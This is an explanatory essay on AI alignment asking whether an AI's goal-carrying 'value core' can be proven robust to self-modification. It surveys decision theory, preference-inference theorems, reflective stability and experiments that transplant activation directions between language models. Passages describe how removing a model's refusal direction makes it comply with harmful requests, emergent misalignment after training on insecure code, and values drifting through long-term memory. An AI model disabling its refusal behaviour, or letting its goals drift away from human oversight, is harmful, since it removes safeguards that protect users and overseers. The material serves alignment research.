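# Provably robust value cores: can the part of a mind that carries its goals be specified so that changes around it cannot corrupt it?

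## What is a value core, and what would it mean to prove one robust?

A value core is the part of a mind, if there is one, that determines what the mind ultimately aims at. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial minds pursue the ends their builders intend. It matters there because capable minds learn, revise their concepts and find better ways to plan, and a sufficiently advanced one might rewrite its own program. If a definable part of the mind holds its aims, a designer could in principle specify that part exactly and prove that changes elsewhere leave the aims intact. There is no settled theory of value cores. Relevant work comes from decision theory, logic, computer security and experiments on neural networks, and much of the difficulty lies in defining what such a proof would have to show.

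### A textbook agent and its rudder

The easiest place to start is the agent of the decision theory textbooks, which consists of a utility function, a world model and a planner. The utility function U gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. The world model M gives the probability of each outcome w if the agent takes action a. The planner searches the available actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

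a* = argmax over a of Σ_w M(w | a) · U(w)

For each action, the planner multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the largest sum. Suppose such an agent runs a seed bank, and its utility function U counts the seeds in the vault that could still sprout in a hundred years. Its model M predicts 9,000 such seeds if the cooling stays on and 200 if it goes off, so the planner keeps it on.

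U determines what this agent brings about only while the rest of the agent uses it correctly. A better M makes the agent more effective at preserving seeds, whereas a different U makes it do something else just as skillfully. But changing one instruction in the planner, so that it looks for the smallest sum instead of the largest, makes the agent switch the cooling off even though U is the same.

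In June 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on alignment as tsvibt, coined separate terms for things this example combines. *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* defines the telopheme as the element that states the goal and that an outsider could use to steer the mind's ultimate effects. U is a clear example. It is compact compared with the behaviour it produces, the agent's structure makes plain that the agent will bring about whatever U ranks highest, and anyone with access can redirect the agent by writing a new U. Redirecting it this way depends on what Benson-Tilsen calls a "big if", because someone must first translate human descriptions of possible worlds faithfully into the agent's own terms.

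The telophore ("goal-bearer") is the structure that makes the telopheme, the statement of the goal, govern action. Without one, Benson-Tilsen says, the telopheme is only "an inscription on a box". If the telophore were defined as the whole rest of the agent, a proof would need every detail of the mind, so he asks for the smallest set of elements that suffices. This set must include more than the decision rule, which cannot turn a goal into effects without a world model, but it need not include everything in that model. If the model updates by Bayes' rule (it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observations well) over a rich enough stock of hypotheses, an observer can expect it to reach correct beliefs about whatever leaves evidence without following any of the updates, just as one can trust a sound theorem prover's conclusions before knowing what they are. Any proof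 that a value core is robust would have to rely on shortcuts of this kind.

The telotect ("goal-maker") is whatever builds the other two. Biological evolution belongs to the telotect of human minds and, for the most part, not to their telophore. Causal decision theory, the rule of choosing acts by what they would cause, is also part of the building process for some agents. An agent that starts with this rule and can rewrite itself will replace it with a successor rule that decides differently in some situations. Since the agent chose to remove the original rule, that rule cannot be what carries its utility function into action over the long run. Anyone looking for a core can therefore exclude from the telophore whatever the building process later changes.

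The three are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, and Benson-Tilsen came to think so himself. When a mind's concepts change, it must decide what its old goal means in the new ones. He first placed the rule for deciding this in the telotect, but in a later note he moved it to the telopheme, because a preference about how to settle ambiguous preferences is itself a preference. He added that if such higher-order preferences involve the whole mind and nobody can write them down, "then the telopheme idea is just confused". He has also accepted that valuing a certain process, or a certain way of being as a mind, should count as a value like any other, which makes the goal harder to distinguish from its bearer. On his account, humans have no telopheme, or not yet. Whether values form a separate part of any realistic mind remains in dispute.

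A modest part of the scheme remains useful. A value core includes at least a telopheme, and a theorem about the core must also account for the telophore, either by including it in the core or by assuming something about it.

### The form of a robustness claim

Write C for the core and R for the surroundings, meaning everything in the mind other than the core, such as its beliefs, concepts, planning and skills. Let D be the class of changes to the surroundings that the claim covers, so that a change d in D turns R into d(R). A robustness claim then has this form:

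for every d in D, the property P holds of C together with d(R)

To call a core robust without naming D and P is like calling a bridge strong without naming a load.

Computer security has a well-developed notion of robustness. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) defines "robust satisfaction" for a component, meaning a program with pieces missing. A component robustly satisfies a property if the complete program has that property no matter what attacker code is linked to the component. *Robust Hyperproperty Preservation for Secure Compilation (Extended Abstract)* (2017) gives the same definition for hyperproperties, which concern a program's whole set of possible runs rather than each run individually. This second definition is probably closer to a claim about aims, since saying that a mind aims at something means saying what it would do across many situations it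 may never meet. However, the attacker in these definitions is limited to what the programming language allows, though that is a very large class of moves. A mind that edits its own program has no such barrier between the core and everything else unless somebody builds one.

Control engineers prove theorems of the same form. A chapter of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the machine under control as a nominal model plus a weighted unknown error, and covers controllers guaranteed to work for every machine in the resulting set. The set includes models of arbitrarily large order (roughly, with any number of internal variables), but each must have exactly the unstable modes of the nominal model, which are the ways the machine runs away if nobody corrects it. This amounts to assuming that the engineers found all of those modes beforehand. If they missed one, the theorem is still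 true but doesn't apply to the real machine.

Claims of this form are easy to establish if one is free to choose D and P. If D contains only revisions to the agent's estimate of next month's electricity price, almost any agent has a robust core. If P requires only that C's record stay the same bit for bit, read-only memory is enough, however wide D is. The seed-bank agent with the reversed planner also satisfies this P, even though the vault is warming up.

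D can also be too wide. If it includes reversing the planner, no utility function can stay in control on its own, so either D must exclude that change or C must include part of the planner. Including part of the planner in C limits self-improvement, because a mind that improves will want to improve its planning, and that part would be off limits. Defining D as "all changes that leave the goal in charge" would make the theorem true by definition. For the theorem to be informative, we must be able to describe D without mentioning the goal's survival, and D must still contain the changes a growing mind is likely to undergo. Such a D will probably be hard to find.

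Proved robustness covers every change d in D, under the stated assumptions, while observed robustness covers only the changes that somebody tried. Benson-Tilsen pointed out in an April 2023 essay on what determines a mind's effects that running a system and checking the results cannot cover all cases even for a function that sorts lists, because there are too many lists. Transplant tests, in which a researcher moves a goal-carrying component into a different mind or setting and looks for the same aim there, also show only observed robustness.

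### Storage, reference and control

If P should require more than an unaltered record of the goal (storage), it could also require that the record still be about the same thing (reference) and still guide the agent's actions (control). The seed-bank agent can lose any one of these and keep the other two.

Suppose a disk fault wipes the file that holds U. The agent has run the vault for years, and its planner has built the goal into routines. It can still tell which seeds would sprout, and it still keeps them cold. The aim persists for now, but nothing remains to check the routines against.

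Now suppose the file stays intact, but the agent learns a new laboratory test, a dye that colours living tissue. The test works so well that the agent comes to define a viable seed by its colour. The planner still maximises what the file names. Only reference has failed, because the file's term for viable seeds now refers to coloured ones, and the agent fills the vault with dead seeds that it has dyed.

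In the last case, the file is intact and the concept is sound, but an upgrade has installed a planner that ranks plans by their electricity bill and does not use the file. The agent still answers correctly when asked how many seeds each plan would save, but it turns off the cooling because that lowers the bill.

Storage is by far the easiest of these to guarantee, but it is the least useful on its own. Reference is harder to guarantee because, as Benson-Tilsen observed in *Does novel understanding imply novel agency values* (2022), a utility function is defined on a set of possible worlds, which are described in the agent's own language. If that language changes, the function may no longer have a clear meaning for the worlds the agent now considers. Control depends on the planner, which is the sort of thing a mind improves over time.

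A goal can also meet all these criteria and still be of little use to people outside the agent. Benson-Tilsen imagines an agent whose utility function is encrypted. The agent decrypts it and acts on it correctly, but observers can neither read the goal nor write a new one. A robustness theorem about that core would guarantee that the agent's goal will persist without telling observers what the goal is.

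### Change from within

The changes in D can come from outside, as with a disk fault, or from the agent itself. Reflective stability concerns the second kind. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given a choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is stable in this way about paperclips, since it only tries to build other paperclip maximisers. An agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility clears some threshold is not guaranteed to keep its way of deciding. It would approve of a successor like itself, but it might equally approve of one that maximises, because it expects the results of building the maximiser to clear the threshold too.

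In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe the design problem as finding alignment mechanisms that the AI would not disable if it had the option. They noted that such problems were not obviously present in the language models of the time, which is why people disagreed about whether they needed solving. Bad goals can be stable too, as the paperclip agent's are. A forum post with the same title as the paper explains that if the AI's goals must be reflectively stable, nobody can change them later, so the designers have to get them very nearly right at the start.

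Should one expect a mind to put its own core under pressure at all? Benson-Tilsen has an argument that it will, and that ordinary ways of installing a goal will not survive. In outline:

1. A highly capable mind has some source of new knowledge.
2. That source brings deep change.
3. A lot of deep change means many strong goal-pursuits at work on every part of the mind.
4. Under that pressure no property, architecture, data format or conceptual scheme stays around unless something makes it stay.
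5. So whatever shapes the mind's goals must do it in a way that also keeps itself in place.

"Deep" here means, roughly, affecting nearly everything already there. *Endo-, dia-, para- and ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), another of his essays, contrasts a change in a language's grammar with the addition of a new word, and a rewrite of a whole program in another style with the addition of a new function. In support of the first two steps, he argued in a January 2023 essay that a strong mind cannot easily stop creating while it works, since using an idea in a new situation already means adapting it. He gave the example of scribes who patched together ways to record one spoken word after another and ended up with new scripts. On the fourth step, *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) says that a strong mind applies its capabilities to itself, so properties that are not stable under reflection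 will probably change. It adds that an observer who does not know which properties can be stable has little reason for confidence in any particular one.

Benson-Tilsen's example of a failed core is a program written as a Bayesian reasoner, with a place in memory labelled "hypotheses". The program looks stable because its update rule stays the same while its beliefs change. But he expects that a mind that grew out of it would come to form its hypotheses elsewhere, so the labelled place would no longer hold what the mind was considering. In the terms used above, the core would still be stored intact, but it would no longer have control.

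One reader replied that the argument was not clear enough to analyse, especially its second and third steps. This seems fair. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and it is hard to see why new understanding, however deep, should come with goal-pursuits of its own. The 2022 essay offers reasons (understanding needs something that uses it and extends it to new cases, and that something may have aims), but it admits to using its terms loosely and says it is unclear whether well-integrated understanding has to change an agent's values at all. *The voyage of novelty* concedes that the relation between novelty and control within a mind is not understood. Another reader doubted that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen partly conceded this point. He guesses that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would eventually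 become stable in some important senses, and he insists only that it will not be the parts people now regard as core architecture.

A commenter on the January essay raised a more empirical objection, that neural networks do a great deal of reasoning that leaves no trace in them, so operation and learning can apparently be separated without much trouble. Benson-Tilsen answered that language models then lack something crucial to human intelligence, even where they perform well. The objection holds for a network whose weights are frozen, but it weakens once the system keeps memories. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal describes a scenario, set several years ahead, in which an AI needs long-term memory to learn new research topics over months, and the memory shifts its propensities. Sometimes the AI thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values; at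 other times it notices that its attitude to, say, democracy has changed and cannot tell why. The scenario is hypothetical, but it relies only on the first two steps of the argument, not the doubtful third.

A remaining reply is that people could stay in charge of how the system updates its goals. If the AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down, then its goals need not be stable on their own, because people can keep them in place. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a page from an online reference work on alignment, includes a comment that besides working out the right settings and building a system that keeps them, one can build a system motivated to defer to human judgment. This alternative avoids having to get every value right at the start, but it also changes what a proof would have to cover. Benson-Tilsen remarked that when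 a human can modify a mind at will, the mind's telophore extends across both the mind and the human, since nothing inside the mind alone explains how its goal survived the human's scrutiny. A proof would therefore have to show that the disposition to defer survives deep change, including changes in the overseers that the AI's own advice brings about.

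## Can an agent's values be separated from its beliefs and reasoning?

Protecting a value core requires identifying it first. This is easy in the textbook agent, because the designer wrote U, M and the planner as separate parts. No one has such a list of parts for a human brain or a trained neural network. Observers usually try to infer what such a mind values from its behavior or its preferences, but theorems show that each of these determines little about its values.

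### One policy, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from how they behave. Most of its methods assume that people act optimally, with or without some random noise. But people also err systematically, so Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational that person is.

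Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person with three objects. A policy π gives the action the person takes in each state. A reward function R assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and corresponds to the utility function of the textbook agent. A planner p is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy from the start, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

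Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since the planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives.

Take a caretaker at the seed bank who has two possible actions each day, cooling on or cooling off. He turns it on from Monday to Saturday and leaves it off on Sunday. At least five pairs fit:

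| Reading | Reward | Planner | The same reward with a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 1 for on, 0 for off | picks the best action, except on Sunday, when it picks the worst | on every day |
| Content | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for the alternative | picks the highest reward | no change |
| Reversed | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for the alternative | picks the lowest reward | off Monday to Saturday, on on Sunday |
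| Indifferent | 0 for everything | follows the routine whatever the reward | anything at all |
| Saboteur | −1 for on, 0 for off | picks the worst action, except on Sunday, when it picks the best | off every day |

Most people would choose the first reading, or perhaps the second if they knew that he keeps Sunday as a day of rest. Nothing in his behaviour favours either of them over the other three.

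The five readings agree about everything the caretaker does now but, as the last column shows, disagree about what he would do with a better planner. An observer who knows only his behaviour therefore cannot say what it would mean for his goal to survive.

Someone who builds an assistant to help the caretaker get what he wants must choose one of the readings, and the assistant can do very badly if that choice is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Since every reward function is compatible with the caretaker's behaviour, the assistant can't rule that one out.

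Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if one can observe an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity here remains even then, because it comes from not knowing how the agent gets from its goal to its actions.

It also affects how one describes a mind that someone has tampered with. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that an AI can force a person into new behaviour, by propaganda or even brain surgery. One compatible pair describes a person who is still rational but now has different goals. Another describes a person with the same goals as before, whose planner no longer uses them. In the terms of the previous section, behaviour alone doesn't show whether the goal changed or only lost control.

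### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

An obvious remedy is Occam's razor. When several theories fit the same data, scientists favour the simple ones. The planner in the first row of the table has an odd exception for Sundays, but the reversed planner looks even more contrived. A preference for simplicity might remove the silly readings and keep the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument runs as follows.

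1. Any compatible pair yields the policy, since one only has to apply p to R. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The content, reversed and indifferent readings need only the policy and a few extra instructions. "Reward whatever π does" is a very short program once π is available.
3. These three readings are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair.

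A similar argument applies to the saboteur. From any compatible pair (p, R), one can build (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that first reverses the sign of the reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Since the new pair adds only a couple of minus signs, simplicity cannot usefully distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as negating a function or picking the largest number take little code. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair the shortest description, but they would already need to know that pair.

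Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. If running time also counts, the indifferent reading still ranks near the top because it takes about as long to run as the policy. The content and reversed readings also rank near the top if the planner can read the reward function's program. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent reading, whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three readings, but it allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

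This shows that bad readings are among the simplest. Favouring simple readings would actively mislead an observer only if the intended reading is more complex than the bad ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove. They point out that a full account of a person's biases contains much numerical detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that thousands of years of trying have produced no simple method for making them.

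This part of the case is weaker. The intended pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If the caretaker's brain works by wanting the seeds to be cold and losing track of Sundays, the shortest program for his policy might contain that desire and that flaw. The other readings would contain the same program plus some extra code, so simplicity would slightly favour the intended one. Disagreement among human judges is not strong evidence against this, because it concerns how people interpret behaviour, not how brains produce it.

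The sign reversal is still a problem despite this objection. The descriptions of the forgetful caretaker and the saboteur differ by only two minus signs. A simplicity advantage that small depends on the choice of programming language, so it would be reckless to rely on it to determine a mind's goals.

The choice among the five readings matters when somebody wants to keep the caretaker's goal and improve everything else. It doesn't matter for predicting the caretaker, because all five readings do that perfectly. The same distinction answers the objection that the argument proves too much because it would also apply to physics. Physicists divide the world into laws and starting conditions, and one could draw that division in a silly way, with "laws" that simply list everything that happens. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any division that gives the right predictions.

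Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which no observation can supply. Humans often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The field has largely accepted that such assumptions are necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result to explain why learning rewards from demonstrations is inherently difficult. Asking people which of two outcomes they prefer also requires assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note that any such method must assume a model of how people form preferences. They tested whether people can be influenced to express preferences that fit the model better.

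### Beliefs and values trade off against each other

In one well-known version of decision theory, an agent's values do not follow from its preferences, even if the observer knows all of those preferences and assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. The rationality assumption is a strong normative one, and it excludes planners that minimise reward or ignore it.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this version, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out its mathematical foundations. The agent has preferences between propositions, such as "the seeds survive the winter", and it can have them about its own actions too. Each proposition X has a probability P(X) and a value V(X). If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each is:

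V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, then some P and V of this kind represent them. One condition is averaging, which requires "A or B" to rank between A and B. Another is that the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so no proposition describes an outcome completely.

The representation isn't unique. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives Bolker's uniqueness theorem in full. Written in terms of P and V, it says that a second pair P′, V′ represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition X,

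P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

with three conditions, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true:

- ad − bc > 0, which makes V′ rise whenever V does and so keeps the ranking the same;
- cV(T) + d = 1, which makes the new probability of T equal 1;
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X, which keeps all the new probabilities positive.

For example, let A be "the seeds survive the winter". The agent gives A a probability of 0.5, with a value of +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The value of T, which amounts to the situation as it stands, is then 0. Now set a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The first condition holds because ad − bc = 1, the second because 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1, and the third as long as the agent values nothing at −2 or below. The results are:

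| | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seeds survive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| The seeds die | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

On the first description, the agent thinks the seeds are as likely to survive as to die, and that their survival would be as good as their death would be bad. On the second, it is fairly confident that they will survive, but thinks their death would be three times as bad as their survival would be good. On both descriptions, the agent values the current situation at 0 and ranks survival above it and death below it.

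The ranking could hardly have changed with so few propositions, so we can test it further by splitting survival into "in good condition", with probability 0.25 and value 2, and "weakened", with probability 0.25 and value 0. The proposition "the seeds are in good condition or dead" then has value (0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 0, so the agent is indifferent between that and weakened seeds. On the second description, "in good condition" has probability 0.5 and value 1, while "weakened" still has value 0. The combined proposition has value (0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2) / 0.75, which is again 0. The theorem guarantees that the two descriptions give the same ranking for all propositions the agent can consider.

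Ordinary learning can't distinguish the two descriptions either, because they still imply all the same preferences after the agent learns that a proposition is true and updates by Bayes' rule.

The two descriptions give different results when somebody edits the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose an engineer raises the probability of survival to 0.9 and leaves the values alone. The current situation is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 if the engineer edits the first description, and 0.9 × 0.667 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 if the engineer edits the second. Now consider a particular way of surviving that the first description values at 0.6, and the second therefore at 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. After the edit, an agent with the first description prefers the current situation to surviving in this way, while an agent with the second has the opposite preference. So "change the beliefs but keep the values"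 can mean two different operations on an agent whose preferences were the same beforehand.

This problem is much milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because V′ always ranks propositions in the same order as V. No permitted transformation can therefore turn an agent that loves seeds into a saboteur. Abram Demski's 2018 post *Probability is real and value is complex* counts the looseness in the theory's favour, since experience suggests that there is "some wiggle room between probability vs preference" when people represent real situations.

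One way to remove it is to assume that the agent's values have no upper or lower limit. Then cV(X) + d can stay positive everywhere only if c = 0. In that case d = 1, the probabilities are fixed, and the values can change only in their scale and zero point. *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, a later account by Bolker, describes the same split geometrically. There is either one candidate for the probability function or a two-dimensional family of candidates, from which these transformations arise. Broome remarks that it is hard to explain intuitively what makes an agent's preferences unbounded in this way.

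Another option is to ask the agent for more preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory gives a unique probability function, but it requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to circumstances. Some of these are causally impossible, such as a bet in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. A 2025 essay, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, objects to asking an agent to rank things it believes cannot happen. In the discussion below the essay, one participant adds that the probability function also becomes unique if the agent can report which of two propositions it finds more probable. That seems the least demanding remedy, although the observer then needs more than the agent's preferences.

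### Values that run through the whole mind

Both theorems concern an outside observer. Benson-Tilsen has questioned whether even someone who could see everything inside a mind would find a separate part that holds its values. In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), he considers the claim that values are essentially "diasystemic", meaning that a value consists of aspects of many of the mind's elements rather than being a separate element itself.

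His example is reaching out to pick some blueberries. The act expresses a value, but where in the mind is that value? The circuits that control his hands work as they do because of the shape of his hands. Deeper circuits coordinate the search for blueberries and correct its mistakes, and these would also be different if his hands were. His visual cortex has been used for this task for years, so it brings blueberries to his attention sooner than another person's would. His spatial memory tracks where the nearest ones are.

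Benson-Tilsen doubts that hand control and vision are separate from a value and merely carry out what some deeper part of the mind has decided. Valuing a thing requires being able to refer to it. He knows what blueberries are through interacting with them, so his ability to refer to them depends on being able to investigate the world by hand. Other hands of similar versatility would do just as well, but something has to play that role. If his ability to refer to blueberries is spread across perception, skill and memory, then so is what makes him value them.

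He doesn't claim to have shown that every mind must be like this. He answers "Maybe!" to the suggestion that a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values apart from its abilities. His firmer claim is only that human values are currently spread out, and he regards even this as partly temporary, because people can write down some of what they value.

His essay also describes a value that is not spread through the mind. Someone who values parliamentary government wants certain questions settled by a certain procedure, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. Benson-Tilsen compares this value to a table, which touches everything resting on it but remains a separate object. The value still has to stay open to what the mind learns. A parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology will lose control to whoever does, and a procedure for governing a mind would lose control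 in the same way if it could not follow a new way of thinking. Such a value also does not take the form of a utility function. One could try to derive a ranking of possible worlds from the parliament's decisions, but doing so in advance might require simulating its debates. If some values are like this, a core might have to contain a procedure.

The blueberry argument doesn't establish that a value consists of the things it depends on. The address on an envelope depends on a postal system, street names and a town, but it is still written in one place, where anyone can protect it from the rain. A mind could similarly store "get blueberries" in a single file, even though the file would mean nothing without eyes, hands or some substitute. The example does show that the file's reference depends largely on things outside the file. Benson-Tilsen's remark about other hands suggests that a proof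 about reference could cover any change after which something still does the job of hands, because the value apparently survives such changes.

### What can restore the division

The theorem about planners and rewards covers only what can be inferred from behaviour, so an observer who can also look inside the agent has more evidence. If the caretaker's phone has an alarm for every day except Sunday, and he swears when he notices, the forgetful reading seems right. If his diary says "Sunday: rest", it seems more likely that he takes Sundays off on purpose.

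Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point in another appendix with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Her reward in the one case is the exact negative of her reward in the other. The difference would be visible in her algorithm:

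- If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 0.5.
- If she wants Bob, it estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if the chance is below 0.5.

This only works if the parts of the algorithm mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain have no names. Someone has to decide which structures count as beliefs and which as preferences, and those decisions are further assumptions that go beyond the data. Some are quite weak, such as the assumption that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs in response to new observations. How many such assumptions are needed, and whether every mind has a component that deserves to be called "preferences", are open questions. Whether language models have separate value modules has to be tested by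 experiment.

Looking inside the agent can also answer the Jeffrey-Bolker result if the agent stores its probabilities somewhere. The seed-bank agent stores them in its model M, which is a separate part, so one can read whether M gives survival a probability of 0.5 or 0.75. Looking inside does not answer Benson-Tilsen's argument, which is already about internal structure.

One can reply that a designer can stipulate the division. Someone who writes a planner, a model and a utility function as three separate programs knows which is which without having to infer it. This also removes both of the other problems for that agent, and Benson-Tilsen himself left the possibility open with his "Maybe!" But the designer fixes only where the goal is stored. What the goal refers to may still depend on the rest of the mind, and the division may stop describing how the mind works once the mind begins to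 rebuild itself. Also, if the designer wants the utility function to express what people value, somebody still has to find out what that is. People have no stipulated division, so the problem of the five caretakers then returns in full.

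## What does moving a goal into another mind show about its robustness?

Once someone has found or stipulated a part of a mind that seems to hold its goal, the direct way to test whether that part would produce the same aim in a different mind is to move it into one. If the seed-bank agent's utility function also made fifty other agents keep seeds cold, that would be some evidence that the function carries the aim by itself. How much evidence depends on what those agents were like beforehand, how the function was connected to them, and how many changes the original agent has yet to go through.

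### The steps of the test

A transplant test goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a component in one mind, the donor, and state what aim it is supposed to produce there.
2. Insert it into another mind, the host, with whatever adapter the two need.
3. Compare the host's aim with the donor's. Compare it also with what the host does when it receives nothing, or a meaningless component of the same size.
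4. Repeat with hosts that differ from the donor in other ways.

Each host mind gives the same core one new set of surroundings, so each run tests a robustness claim against only one of the changes the claim covers.

There is no standard protocol for moving a goal into another mind. The closest published experiments use language models and move things much smaller than a goal: a direction in the model's internal activity, a set of weight changes, or a block of layers.

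### Moving a direction

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Some of its dispositions correspond to directions in the space of these activations. Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging the activations for harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

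Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved refusal directions between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. (The lead author is Marcus Armstrong, not the Stuart Armstrong who worked with Mindermann.) Two models encode the same text in different numbers, so the team ran both on the same prompts and fitted a linear map from the donor's activations to the host's. They scored each transplant by its recovery:

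R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

Here E is the share of harmless requests that the host refuses, measured with the direction carried over from the donor, with the host's own direction, and with neither. A recovery of 100% means the donor's direction works as well as the host's own.

The result depended almost entirely on the map. When the team fitted it on 5,400 ordinary questions, the average recovery over 100 pairs was 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2%, and random directions gave at most 1%. Model size made little difference, since a direction from a model with 1 billion parameters gave 101% recovery in a host with 70 billion.

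Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a less encouraging result with a different disposition. He trained four small models from different families on insecure code, and they began putting code into answers to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own "misalignment direction" cut the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction mapped from another model cut it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve combinations. But in all six, a random direction or one at right angles to the mapped one did about as well, so these cuts don't show that the mapping succeeded. Syed's explanation is that the host models were sensitive to any push in that region.

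In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a direction associated with broadly harmful answers from one Qwen2.5 model and injected it into another that shared only its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. The difference is well outside the reported error of 0.26 points, but the effect is small and comes from a single model family.

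### Moving weights and layers

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to some purpose by changing its weights, the numbers that training sets. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and added the difference to another version of the model. In one case, adding the difference from Llama 3.0 to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on a test of following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% scored by Llama 3.1's own tuned version.

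They then varied the host, which makes this the closest of these experiments to the full test. They fine-tuned five public checkpoints, or intermediate versions, from the training of OLMo 2 7B, each on the same mathematics data, and moved the resulting weight differences between them. The scores below are percentages on a set of school mathematics problems.

| Host checkpoint | Alone | With the difference from checkpoint 1 | With the difference from checkpoint 3 | After its own fine-tuning |
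|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, early in the main training stage | 13.2 | – | 14.3 | 45.1 |
| 2, middle of that stage | 19.4 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
| 3, end of that stage | 24.4 | 32.0 | – | 60.4 |
| 4, middle of a second stage | 64.5 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 75.7 |
| 5, end of the second stage | 65.5 | 19.6 | 70.3 | 75.5 |

The difference from checkpoint 1 destroys more than half of the host's existing ability in checkpoints 4 and 5, but a researcher who had tried it only in checkpoints 2 and 3 would have concluded that it helps. These checkpoints are later stages of the same model, so they relate to checkpoint 1 roughly as a growing mind relates to its earlier self. However, the component carries a skill, and a value might behave differently.

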